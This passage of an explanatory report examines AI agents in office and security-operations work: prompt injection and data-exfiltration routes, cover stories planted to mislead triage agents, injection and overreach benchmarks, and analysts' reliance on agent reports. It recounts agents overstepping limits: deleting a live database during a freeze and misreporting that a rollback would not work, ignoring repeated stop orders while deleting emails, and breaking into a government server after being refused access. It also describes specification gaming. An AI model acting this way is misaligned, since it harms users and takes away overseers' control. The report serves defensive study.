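According to the AI Agent Knowledge Base, a wiki, Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent act on its own within a session if it meets no more than two of the three conditions. An agent that meets all three needs human approval or some other reliable check. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison approves of Lockdown Mode and argues that removing one of the three conditions is the only solution.

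It is hard to be sure that an agent has no channel left for sending data out. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) lists web requests, email, posts on collaboration platforms, links that a user later clicks, and lookups in the internet's address directory, which can pass through controls that block ordinary web traffic. EchoLeak used an image, which few people would think of as a way to send data. Lists of approved addresses also go out of date. In September 2025, Willison reported that a Salesforce agent's list still contained an expired web domain. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales leads through it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from generating links to untrusted addresses.

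The arithmetic also applies only to theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete records or dismiss an alert doesn't need to receive anything back. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode. A triage agent investigating the 02:10 login could not leak the employee's mailbox if it had no outward channel, but a thief might still get the agent to close the ticket.

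The consequences are more serious when an agent can change the system it runs on. *ASTELD* (2026) draws on Microsoft's analysis of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own device and meets all three conditions. An injected instruction could make it install software or rewrite its memory files, so that the instruction would remain after a restart. Blocking outward traffic would not prevent this, so the user would also need to restrict what the agent can write.

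### False evidence contains no instruction

An attacker can mislead an agent with false evidence instead of hidden instructions. Suppose the thief in the 02:10 case opens the accounting employee's calendar and adds a business trip to the country he is logging in from. The agent finds the trip and concludes that the login is harmless. A filter for hidden instructions would not catch the entry, and a human analyst could make the same mistake.

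Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had language models review alerts in a simulated company with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. The models were told to treat every field as untrusted data, but cover stories written into attacker-controlled fields still led them to dismiss real attacks. Even without cover stories, the models removed 90% of the false alarms from the analysts' queue, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks they reviewed. Because the models already made frequent errors, a cover story only had to sway doubtful cases in the attacker's favour.

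False evidence can also come from outside the company, through the threat intelligence that SOCs read, which includes published reports on attackers, their methods and the software flaws they use. For *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on security news, technical reports and vulnerability records. They gave it the opening sentences of genuine reports and had it write false continuations. One continuation described a Chinese state-sponsored group as Russian but also contained some true statements.

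Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience then each judged whether 28 genuine and 28 generated texts were true or fake. Together they accepted 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 genuine texts (74%) as true. Ranade and colleagues give the overall accuracy as 36.8% in one sentence and 47.5% in the next. Their counts match the 47.5% figure, which is slightly worse than chance.

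The result is weaker evidence about working analysts than it may seem. The participants called 76% of all samples true, so they may have leaned towards believing whatever they read. They could not look anything up, whereas a working analyst can check who published a report and whether anyone else confirms it. The ten participants also judged the same small pool of texts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) singles out this study among several whose human evaluations are too small. The study does show that experienced people could not pick out the fakes by reading alone, even though the model that wrote them was far weaker than current ones.

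An agent may make a false report more convincing when it passes it on. In a proof of concept in *AuthRank* (2025), which used about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news, one poisoned text misled an assistant about a web domain that an attacker was keeping for later use. An analyst who asked about the domain would have seen only the assistant's answer. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns of a similar effect with logs. An analyst may believe invented signs of an intrusion because they come from a system whose other findings are sound.

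*AuthRank* proposes scoring sources by credibility, which is a sensible defence against an unknown blog. It is less useful when an attacker gets into a source that people already trust, a possibility that *ARBITRA* (2026) considers. The attacker need not add false claims, because rewording a report can be enough to stop software from recognising the methods it describes. In the 02:10 case, the better protection is evidence that the thief cannot edit, such as the travel department's bookings or a phone call to the employee.

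### What the defences achieve on newer models

Resistance to hidden instructions varies greatly between models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on tasks that included legal filings and confidential correspondence, with instructions planted in the material they read. Attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2, 58.1% against GPT-5.4, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. These agents ran on different companies' software, but the gap between the GPT models and Claude was similar when they all ran on OpenClaw, with rates of 65.0% for GPT-5.2, 59.1% for GPT-5.4 and 12.5% for Claude. Most of the difference between them therefore seems to come from the models.

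Redirecting an email was among the most effective attacks, working in up to 88.2% of cases. It is also a realistic threat to office staff, since the agent completes its task but sends the email to the wrong recipient.

Attacks on the model OSS-120B succeeded 30.9% of the time, about half the rate for the GPT models, because it could handle less text and often missed the planted instructions. An employer comparing products should check whether an agent with a low rate resisted the attack or never read the instructions.

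*AgentAudit* (2026) also found a wide gap between models. On its email injection task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored above 90 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 30, the maximum the scale allows after a critical failure. These are trust scores on one task, so they cannot be converted into success rates or compared with DTap's percentages.

Even a 9.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If twenty emails each had an independent 9.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.905²⁰, or about 86%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will probably resist similar ones. But sending another email takes almost no effort, and the attacker can vary the approach.

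No available defence is sufficient alone. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no single strategy that did well on robustness, coverage, cost and use at scale. Stronger protection consistently took more time and computing, which a SOC will notice when its agents work through thousands of alerts.

The more promising approach is to restrict what a deceived model can decide. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. For the remaining alerts, Google's Gemini 4 could close a case only when it reported high confidence. As a result, 80% of the detected attacks reached an analyst whatever the model concluded. An attacker who adapted his cover stories to the system tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. With so few attempts, though, all seven would fail about 6% of the time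 even if one in three normally succeeded. In three new simulated environments, the model wrongly dismissed four attacks.

### What staff training can and cannot do

The main defence against prompt injection has to be in the software and its permissions, because companies can't rely on training employees to recognise it as they do phishing. In EchoLeak, the employee did not have to open the attacker's email, click anything or approve anything, and the visible result gave her no useful warning. In a SOC, the planted text arrives in a log that the agent may process before any analyst sees it. Judging by the ten professionals in Ranade and colleagues' study, training also can't teach analysts to spot a well-written false report from its wording.

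People still decide what an agent may read and where it may send things. In the ShadowLeak tests, for example, someone had connected ChatGPT's research agent to the Gmail account. An employee who understands the three conditions can keep an agent that browses the web away from her mailbox, which is much easier to learn than how to recognise hidden instructions. Willison addresses his warning to users because they can combine tools in ways that no vendor has checked.

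This reply holds only for employees who have a choice, and many don't. The employee in the EchoLeak scenario was using a standard company product and could not have known that a Teams service would relay requests to outside addresses. The vendor and the administrators who set the defaults make those decisions. Employers should teach staff which connections are dangerous and block the worst combinations, so that one person's mistake doesn't expose a whole mailbox.

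Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the specific fields that support any harmless verdict, and having a person review the case before anyone drops it. Analysts need different training for this review, so that they ask who could have written each cited field. If the argument for closing the 02:10 ticket depends on a calendar entry that the person who logged in could have created, the analyst should look for confirmation elsewhere.

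## Overreach: when an agent exceeds its instructions without an attacker

Even with no attacker involved, an agent can do damage through overreach, which means acting beyond what its user meant or allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, drew attention to a small example in August. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and it took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

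### Where overreach comes from

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as out of scope if the request did not authorise it, openly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive. By this definition, an assistant looking for one supplier invoice can open five without overreaching, but it overreaches if it also opens a personnel file listed as sensitive, even if it changes nothing.

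There are four main causes, and a clearer instruction reliably helps with only one of them.

| Cause | Example | Would a clearer instruction have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Asked to clean up a folder, the agent deletes a file that the user needed | Usually |
| Lost or ignored restriction | Told to wait for approval, the agent goes ahead | No, the instruction was already clear |
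| Shortcut that breaks an unstated rule | Asked to book a class, the agent removes another customer from the waiting list | Only if the user had foreseen the shortcut |
| False belief | Asked to close the accounts of staff who have left, the agent closes the account of someone on parental leave | Rarely, because the agent needed better information |

In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, a folder held two rubbish files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the login details for a live system. When a user casually asked for a clean-up, agents from three of the four products tested deleted the backup. The instruction "Delete only the temporary files" would probably have saved it.

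Shortcuts are hard to rule out in an agent's instructions because a user can't think of them all. In their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A triage agent told to reduce the number of open tickets could do the same by closing them without resolving them. The agencies also warn of over-optimisation, where an agent takes extreme steps towards a goal because nothing enforces a limit. They add that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, so that a minor error becomes a major one.

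Overreach often also depends on a weakness in another system. In the gym case, a specialist told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the user's goal triggered the incident, the AI's autonomy accelerated it, and the gym's broken authorisation was the vulnerability. A booking system that enforced its own rules would have rejected the change.

### "Organize customer communications"

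*Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security*, by Cooke, a strategist at the security vendor Proofpoint, describes a hypothetical agent with access to a company's email and customer database. An employee asks it to "organize customer communications". The agent interprets the request broadly and emails confidential prices to the wrong contact. Cooke calls this semantic privilege escalation, because the agent stays within its permissions but uses its access more broadly than the user intended.

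The employee probably had no intention about prices, because it never occurred to her that the agent would write to anyone. The definition of overreach covers this case only if "what its user meant" excludes anything she would have refused if the agent had asked first. The email is overreach by that test. If she had asked the agent to send the prices to one customer and it had picked another with a similar name, it would have made an ordinary mistake in a job she had given it rather than overreached.

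Qu and colleagues' definition is less useful here because it requires someone to set out the limits before the agent starts, which they acknowledge is not always possible. Nobody could list everything that "organize" permits.

The agent made an error, because "organize" usually means sort, an email to an outsider is hard to take back, and one question would have settled the matter. The employee's request was vague, but no vaguer than requests people make to colleagues, who would know not to send out prices. The most important error was the designer's. Any agent will misread some requests, and whoever set this one up let it send confidential material outside the company without a check. Had it been able only to prepare drafts, the same misreading would have left an unsent email in a folder. (Whose mistake caused the damage is a different question from who must answer for it.)

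### Three incidents

Real agents have overreached in three well-documented incidents, though none took place in an ordinary office or a SOC. The first involved a commercial product, the second a personal assistant, and the third an agent that an AI laboratory was running itself.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent, which builds applications from requests in plain language. He had declared a freeze and ordered "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent ran database commands anyway and deleted live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin discovered the deletion too late to intervene. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data himself, Fortune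 (2025) reported.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" after some database queries came back empty. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for any failure, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. The public record is consistent with the agent ignoring a restriction, possibly while also wrongly treating the data as already gone. The Stack was sceptical of the whole affair. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts, the "production" system was a quickly built test project,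 and Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback. These are fair reasons to think the damage was small, but they don't change the fault Masad admitted, that an agent doing development work could delete live data. The same could happen in any office where a manager announces a freeze but leaves the agent's write access in place.

Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta, had a similar experience with the OpenClaw agent in February 2026. In posts that Willison reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room in the model's input. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting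 everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep.

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut down all its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent acknowledged violating her instruction and promised not to do it again. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

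Of the three incidents, this one is closest to office work, since an employee could connect the same kind of assistant to a work mailbox. It also shows how a pilot can miss a problem. The agent followed the instruction on the small inbox because the session was too short to trigger compaction. Compaction explains the first deletion but not why the agent failed to obey three orders to stop. If the agent had been given permission to read mail but not delete it, neither problem would have led to deletions.

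According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the third agent belonged to OpenAI, which was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. Its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When that site also refused it access, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

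Nobody tried to stop the breach because nobody noticed it. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff began dealing with it the next day.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the government said the site held only aggregated data.

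The agent took a shortcut past a refusal that any employee would have understood. The incident shows what a capable model can do while pursuing an ordinary research question, but it is weak evidence about an office assistant with its vendor's safeguards switched on. It applies more directly to security teams, which may have to investigate break-ins by agents whose operators meant no harm. Services Australia did not detect the intrusion and learned of it only from the company whose agent was responsible.

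### How often models cross a stated limit

Incident reports can't show how common overreach is, because nobody counts the tasks in which agents stay within their instructions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving eight language models 30 security-testing tasks that were impossible to complete within the client's stated limits. In one task, the agent has an ordinary user's login to a helpdesk and must check whether it can retrieve a code from a restricted ticket. Its instructions say to avoid changing who owns a ticket, but the only way to read the code is to assign the ticket to itself. An obedient agent tries the permitted request, finds that it fails and stops.

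Each model attempted every task three times without limits and six times with them, three with the limits stated casually and three with them set out as formal rules. In the runs with limits, an agent could return the code only by breaking them, and agents did so in 227 of 1,440 runs. A separate AI model then read the records of the remaining runs and found another 331 violations. In 46 of these, the agent had obtained the code by a forbidden action but never handed it in. Some agents appeared to recognise that they had gone out of scope and spent the rest of the run looking for a permitted route.

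| Model | Tasks solved without limits | Runs that broke the stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 68% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 39% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 24% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 13% |

The AI judge was somewhat too strict. In a blind check of 100 runs, a human expert agreed with 36 of the 50 violations it had reported and found none that it had missed. Correcting for this lowers the violation rate for Opus 4.8 from 30% to 23% and for Sonnet 4.6 from 66% to 62%. Opus 4.8, the more capable of the two, still broke the limits much less often. Trinity's low rate is less reassuring, because Trinity solved only 12% of the tasks and may not have got far enough to break many rules. Formal rules did not consistently work better than casual wording.

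Qu and colleagues tested a more common situation, in which the agent could finish the job without overreaching. They ran about 7,500 trials of 500 programming scenarios on four products. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of trials in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. For the three models tested in all four products, the rates were 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and 5.4% to 27.7% in the others. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, although its figures exclude trials that ran out of time. The software around a model can therefore affect overreach more than the choice of model does.

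Stating the agent's limits also reduced overreach, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do cut overreach from 17.1% to zero for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code. When the researchers varied the scenarios at random, the reduction for the same model and tool was only 2.6 percentage points.

These percentages don't predict how often an assistant will overreach in an accounts department. Caldwell and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on how often agents would overreach if a permitted route to the goal also existed. That is reasonable for stated limits, but most limits in an office are unstated, and Qu and colleagues' results suggest that agents cross unstated limits more often. The ScopeBench tasks also resemble a hacking contest. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual or may treat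 the rules as part of a game, and Caldwell and colleagues can't tell which effect is stronger.

Qu and colleagues' method probably raises their rates in another way, because they kept only scenarios where a cautious agent and a reckless one would behave differently. Many everyday tasks give an agent little opportunity to overreach. They also ran the products with the permission gate off, so an employee who leaves it on should see some of these actions blocked or held for approval. Both studies are more useful for comparing products and controls than for estimating risk. ScopeBench applies most directly to security teams that use agents for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

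### People exceed instructions too

One objection is that these problems are not unique to AI. An employee asked to tidy a shared drive may delete the wrong folder, and engineers were wiping live databases long before agents existed. Neither benchmark tested people on the same tasks, so their results don't show that agents overreach more often than employees do. Some remedies, such as Replit's separation of development and live databases, would protect a company from careless engineers as well as agents.

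The case for treating agents differently depends on what happens after the first wrong step. One difference is that agents act faster. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 report from the company PocketOS that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored beside it in nine seconds. Yue was watching and had about three minutes, which still wasn't enough. The six agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

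Even a low rate of overreach matters when an agent handles many tasks. Suppose an employee and an agent each overreach in 1% of their tasks. An employee who does 20 tasks a day overreaches about once a week, while an agent that does 2,000 overreaches 20 times a day. The agent's errors are also likely to resemble one another because every copy uses the same model, whereas fifty employees will rarely misread the same request in the same way.

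The threat of losing her job or being prosecuted can deter an employee from ignoring a direct order, but an agent faces no similar consequences. OpenClaw's promise to Yue that it would not happen again was just more generated text and did not retrain the model. Software could save such a promise as a standing instruction, but the agent had already failed to follow an instruction. Deterrence can still work on the companies that build and run agents. Cyprus Mail reports that Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responded to the Medicare case by urging governments to enforce existing laws against unauthorised intrusion before writing new ones.

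Designers can do more about an agent's readiness to stop and ask than about its other differences from an employee. A new employee who is unsure whether "organize" includes writing to customers will usually ask someone, partly out of fear of getting it wrong. An agent asks only if its training or the surrounding software makes it do so. The six agencies recommend that, by default, agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and the results for OpenHands suggest that this can work without leaving more jobs unfinished. But an agent may act on a false belief without registering any uncertainty, and so not ask. For example, the agent that closes the account of someone on parental leave has found her name on what looks like a list of people who have left the company. Requiring approval for every account closure would catch this mistake only if the approver checked the name.

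## Reliance: when analysts accept an agent's work, and what happens to their skills

Requiring approval before an agent closes an account helps only if the approver looks at the case. Analysts face the same problem on ordinary tickets, where the agent gives them a finished report with a verdict, which they can file, change or redo from scratch. Filing reports with too little checking lets attacks through, but rechecking every line can take longer than working the ticket by hand.

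### Automation bias and justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. In the 02:10 case, suppose the agent's report gives a business trip as the explanation, but the attached log also shows a new rule forwarding the accounting employee's mail to an outside address. An analyst who sees both and still closes the ticket as travel shows automation bias. The bias can also lead analysts to check less. An analyst who would have opened the mailbox when working by hand may skip it because the report doesn't mention it.

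Relying on an agent isn't a bias in itself. If the agent has judged several hundred travel logins correctly and nothing in the report contradicts its verdict, analysts can reasonably accept that verdict, as they do a good colleague's, even if it turns out to be wrong.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well an analyst judges an agent's work. Suppose an agent drafts 100 reports and 5 are wrong. One analyst rejects those 5, while another accepts them and rejects 5 sound reports. Both have accepted 95%. Telling the two analysts apart requires knowing which reports were wrong. Showing that the agent caused the second analyst's mistakes also requires knowing how she would have judged the same tickets without seeing its reports.

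### 108 tickets in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who used an agent on live tickets. During a 14-month study, two doctoral students from the University of South Florida worked shifts as Tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC and built an agent based on what they saw. Most of their coworkers were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week and stayed for one to two years.

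The researchers noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system into the next and waiting, so they gave the agent that job. It checks an outside address against threat intelligence, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, and looks up whose machine it is. It then drafts a report in the format the SOC already used. The agent has only read access, so its mistakes cannot change any system, but they can still mislead the analyst who reads the draft.

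Other analysts could use the agent only in the last four months, and only if the managers considered them experienced. Six of them used it on 108 tickets between 29 April and 31 July 2026, and three of the six accounted for 100 of those tickets. For each ticket, the researchers compared the agent's draft with the report the analyst filed.

Software scored how much of the draft's wording survived the analyst's edits, and the median was 96.7%. Scores run high because even a report that an analyst writes from scratch gets about 50% for naming the same addresses and machines. Analysts seldom edited heavily; at least 95% of the draft survived in 59 tickets, and less than 75% survived in 28.

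Analysts reused all or part of the text in 98 tickets (91%), but they kept the agent's verdict in only 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). In the other 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report with no action. Analysts therefore appear to have used the agent's investigative work but often made the decision themselves. Banstola and colleagues' counts for each verdict also show which way the analysts leaned.

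| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts made the agent's verdict less severe in 34 tickets and more severe in 2. They overturned none of its 38 benign drafts. Those drafts may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless and these analysts knew the network. But a wrongly accepted benign verdict is the most dangerous result of automation bias, and a ticket looks the same whether the analyst checked it thoroughly or barely read it.

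The 69% for recommendations also overstates how often analysts followed the agent's advice. A draft with a benign verdict recommends no action, so analysts had nothing to delete in those 38 tickets. In the other 70, they kept the recommendation 36 times, about half.

In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. Fifteen of these concerned one type of alert, which fires when a device appears to use a Cloudflare tunnel to make a private machine reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students who run their own servers. The analysts knew how common this was on campus, but none of the agent's tools could supply that information. Banstola and colleagues reasonably conclude that the agent lacked background knowledge and did not reason badly. However, analysts who assume that these tunnels belong to students would also dismiss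 one that an attacker had opened, and anyone who reopened the ticket would find no sign in the filed report that the evidence had been doubtful.

In seven tickets, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues count one of these as a clear mistake by the agent, which reported a malware sample as present on the machine when the alert had only cited it as background reading. They regard the other six as judgement calls. In a separate ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that none of its tools had returned, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from. The researchers take this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is the only fabrication they found in the 108 tickets, so there is very little evidence for judging vigilance.

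### What the screenshots changed

In the first four weeks after the agent became available, analysts used it on only three tickets. It reported its lookups as text, which analysts did not want to accept even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. When they worked without the agent, analysts attached screenshots of the source pages to their reports, so the researchers changed the agent's software to do this too. From 28 May, it opened the source page for each lookup and put a screenshot in the draft.

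Use then rose from almost nothing to 47.9% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks that the researchers tracked. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 tickets after the change.

A language model can invent a lookup result that reads like a real one. The model in this study could produce only text, so it could not have made the picture. An analyst can therefore use the picture to confirm in a few seconds that the source shows what the draft reports. This is much faster than repeating the lookup, and it gives the analyst a reason to rely on the draft. Median reuse rose from 50.0% before the change to 96.7% after it, but the earlier figure comes from three tickets, too few to mean much. The analysts were also getting used to the agent, and the researchers later revised its report layout, both of which may explain some of the rise.

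Screenshots guard against invented evidence, but they don't show that the evidence supports the verdict or that the agent looked everywhere it should have. In the 02:10 case, the draft could include a genuine screenshot of the employee's calendar, showing the trip that the thief had entered. The screenshot would make the draft more persuasive, even though nobody had opened the mailbox that contained the forwarding rule.

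Analysts could also rewrite the agent's standing instructions, for example to change the order of its checks or the layout of its reports. Median reuse was 98.2% in the 55 tickets with rewritten instructions and 69.8% in the 38 with the original ones. Banstola and colleagues link the higher reuse to growing trust. But an agent that writes the way an analyst likes will need less editing whether or not it is right, so the higher reuse doesn't show that the trust was deserved.

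### Time saved, accuracy unknown

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time spent on each ticket. They based this largely on what the analysts told them. One analyst thought the agent halved the time, another put the saving at 40%, and the third put it at 10 minutes per ticket.

Recorded times partly support the claim that the agent saves time. The first analyst closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes with the agent, and had estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The second took 7.6 minutes, against an estimate of 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the agent could have saved or lost time depending on the tickets. The recorded times include interruptions, so the real saving may be larger. But nobody timed the analysts working without the agent, and they may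 have chosen tickets that suited it.

The study cannot measure whether the verdicts were right, so the high rate of reuse could come from careful analysts using a good agent or careless analysts using a mediocre one. The analysts had read the agent's draft before they decided, so their decisions are not an independent check on it. Nobody reworked the tickets without the agent, though the researchers suggest doing so as a next step. Even a second analyst's opinion would not always settle whether a verdict was right, because a missed attack may be discovered only when it does damage months later.

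The study's analysts were probably more careful than most, because they were experienced and used the agent at their own risk, without the SOC's official approval. The researchers wonder whether trust would change once management approved such a system. One analyst already showed some sign of dependence in the last two weeks, telling the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", meaning the agent.

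### From explaining a command to delivering a verdict

Three years earlier, analysts used language models differently. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The chatbot had no access to the internet or the company's systems, so analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted to ask about. They asked for help with computer commands in 31% of the questions, usually for an explanation of what a command did, and for help with writing in 22%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

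Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves. This is probably due in part to the set-up, since the chatbot couldn't see the logs it needed to give a sound verdict, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. GPT-4's explanations can also influence analysts who haven't asked for a verdict, because it often pointed out suspicious behaviour while explaining a command. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether analysts decided faster or better. Ndichu and colleagues add that the study covers one organisation and that nobody has replicated it.

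An agent like South Florida's puts a verdict in every report, even when the analyst would rather form their own view first. Singh and colleagues recommend showing the log excerpts by default and leaving out the labels "malicious" and "benign". They also cite research in which delaying the AI's output reduced over-reliance but risked making people disregard good advice.

*Integrating large language models into security incident response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of incident summaries involving 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors, while summaries that analysts and the model wrote together took less effort and became more readable and consistent. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, which can be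 compared with the log. An analyst who has worked the incident may notice a missing fact, but a manager who sees only the summary probably won't.

Practitioners worry about accepting too much of an agent's work. In the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, which covered 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, they almost always gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. The interviewers chose the five risks to be rated, so the ranking partly reflects their selection. The other four were invented answers, bias, declining model performance and data leaks. To explain their concern about over-reliance, practitioners cited fatigue and time pressure, and thought that a wrong answer with a coherent explanation was easy to believe. They also said that analysts feel less accountable when a system shares in the decision.

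One SOC manager predicted how people could stop checking a tool that works well. They would skip one review because that is easier, then another, until the model was making decisions that no one had chosen to give it. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the output. Most interviewees wanted models to lean towards false alarms, because a person can discard a false alarm but may never see a missed attack.

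### Half an attack among 941 alerts

Such habits are hard to resist, as a simple example shows. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and an agent catches 95% of the attacks but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless alerts. On average, it sorts the alerts as follows:

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| Marked benign | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
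| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The agent is right 95% of the time about both kinds of alert, but only about 16% of its flags (9.5 out of 59) are real attacks. Investigating the flags is tedious for an analyst but manageable, because there are only 59 of them and about one in six is an attack.

The alerts marked benign are much worse to check. A batch of 941 contains half an attack on average, or one missed attack per 1,882 alerts. Checking the batch at five minutes per alert takes 78 hours, so the analyst would spend about 157 hours, or nearly four working weeks, for each attack found. Almost every check confirms that the agent was right, so she learns from experience that checking is pointless, as it is for nearly any single ticket.

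An analyst who approved the whole pile unread would be correct 99.95% of the time, so agreement with the agent is almost useless as a sign of careful work. Overall accuracy is also misleading. A program that called every alert harmless would miss every attack, but it would be right about 990 of the 1,000 alerts, or 99%, compared with the agent's 95%.

Attacks may be far rarer in real SOCs. In the large SOC where only 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks, about one in every 190,000 alerts the same agent marked benign would be an attack. An analyst is unlikely to stay attentive while reviewing that many correct verdicts.

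An agent that leans towards false alarms, as the practitioners want, would miss fewer attacks, but analysts could still miss the ones it flags. Suppose a more cautious version catches 99% of attacks but flags 20% of the harmless alerts. The alerts it marks as benign would then include only 0.1 attacks on average. The analyst would have about 208 flags to investigate, fewer than 5% of them real, and might start to dismiss flags out of habit. This could still be the better setting for a SOC with enough staff.

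Random spot checks can reveal an agent that has begun to fail badly, but they rarely catch an individual miss. If the analyst in the original example rechecks 5% of the benign pile, or 47 alerts, she will find a missed attack about once in 40 batches. Fixed rules like those in Canale's system make more sense, for example one that sends every ticket about an administrator's account to a person. A SOC can also slip in test alerts with known answers, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The test alerts give analysts something to find and show the employer which of them are still checking. They also provide the known answers that the South Florida study lacked.

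The example assumes that the agent's errors are random. But an attacker may write a false explanation into the logs so that the agent marks the attack as benign. The alerts marked benign may therefore include more real attacks than the average suggests.

### Bainbridge's argument

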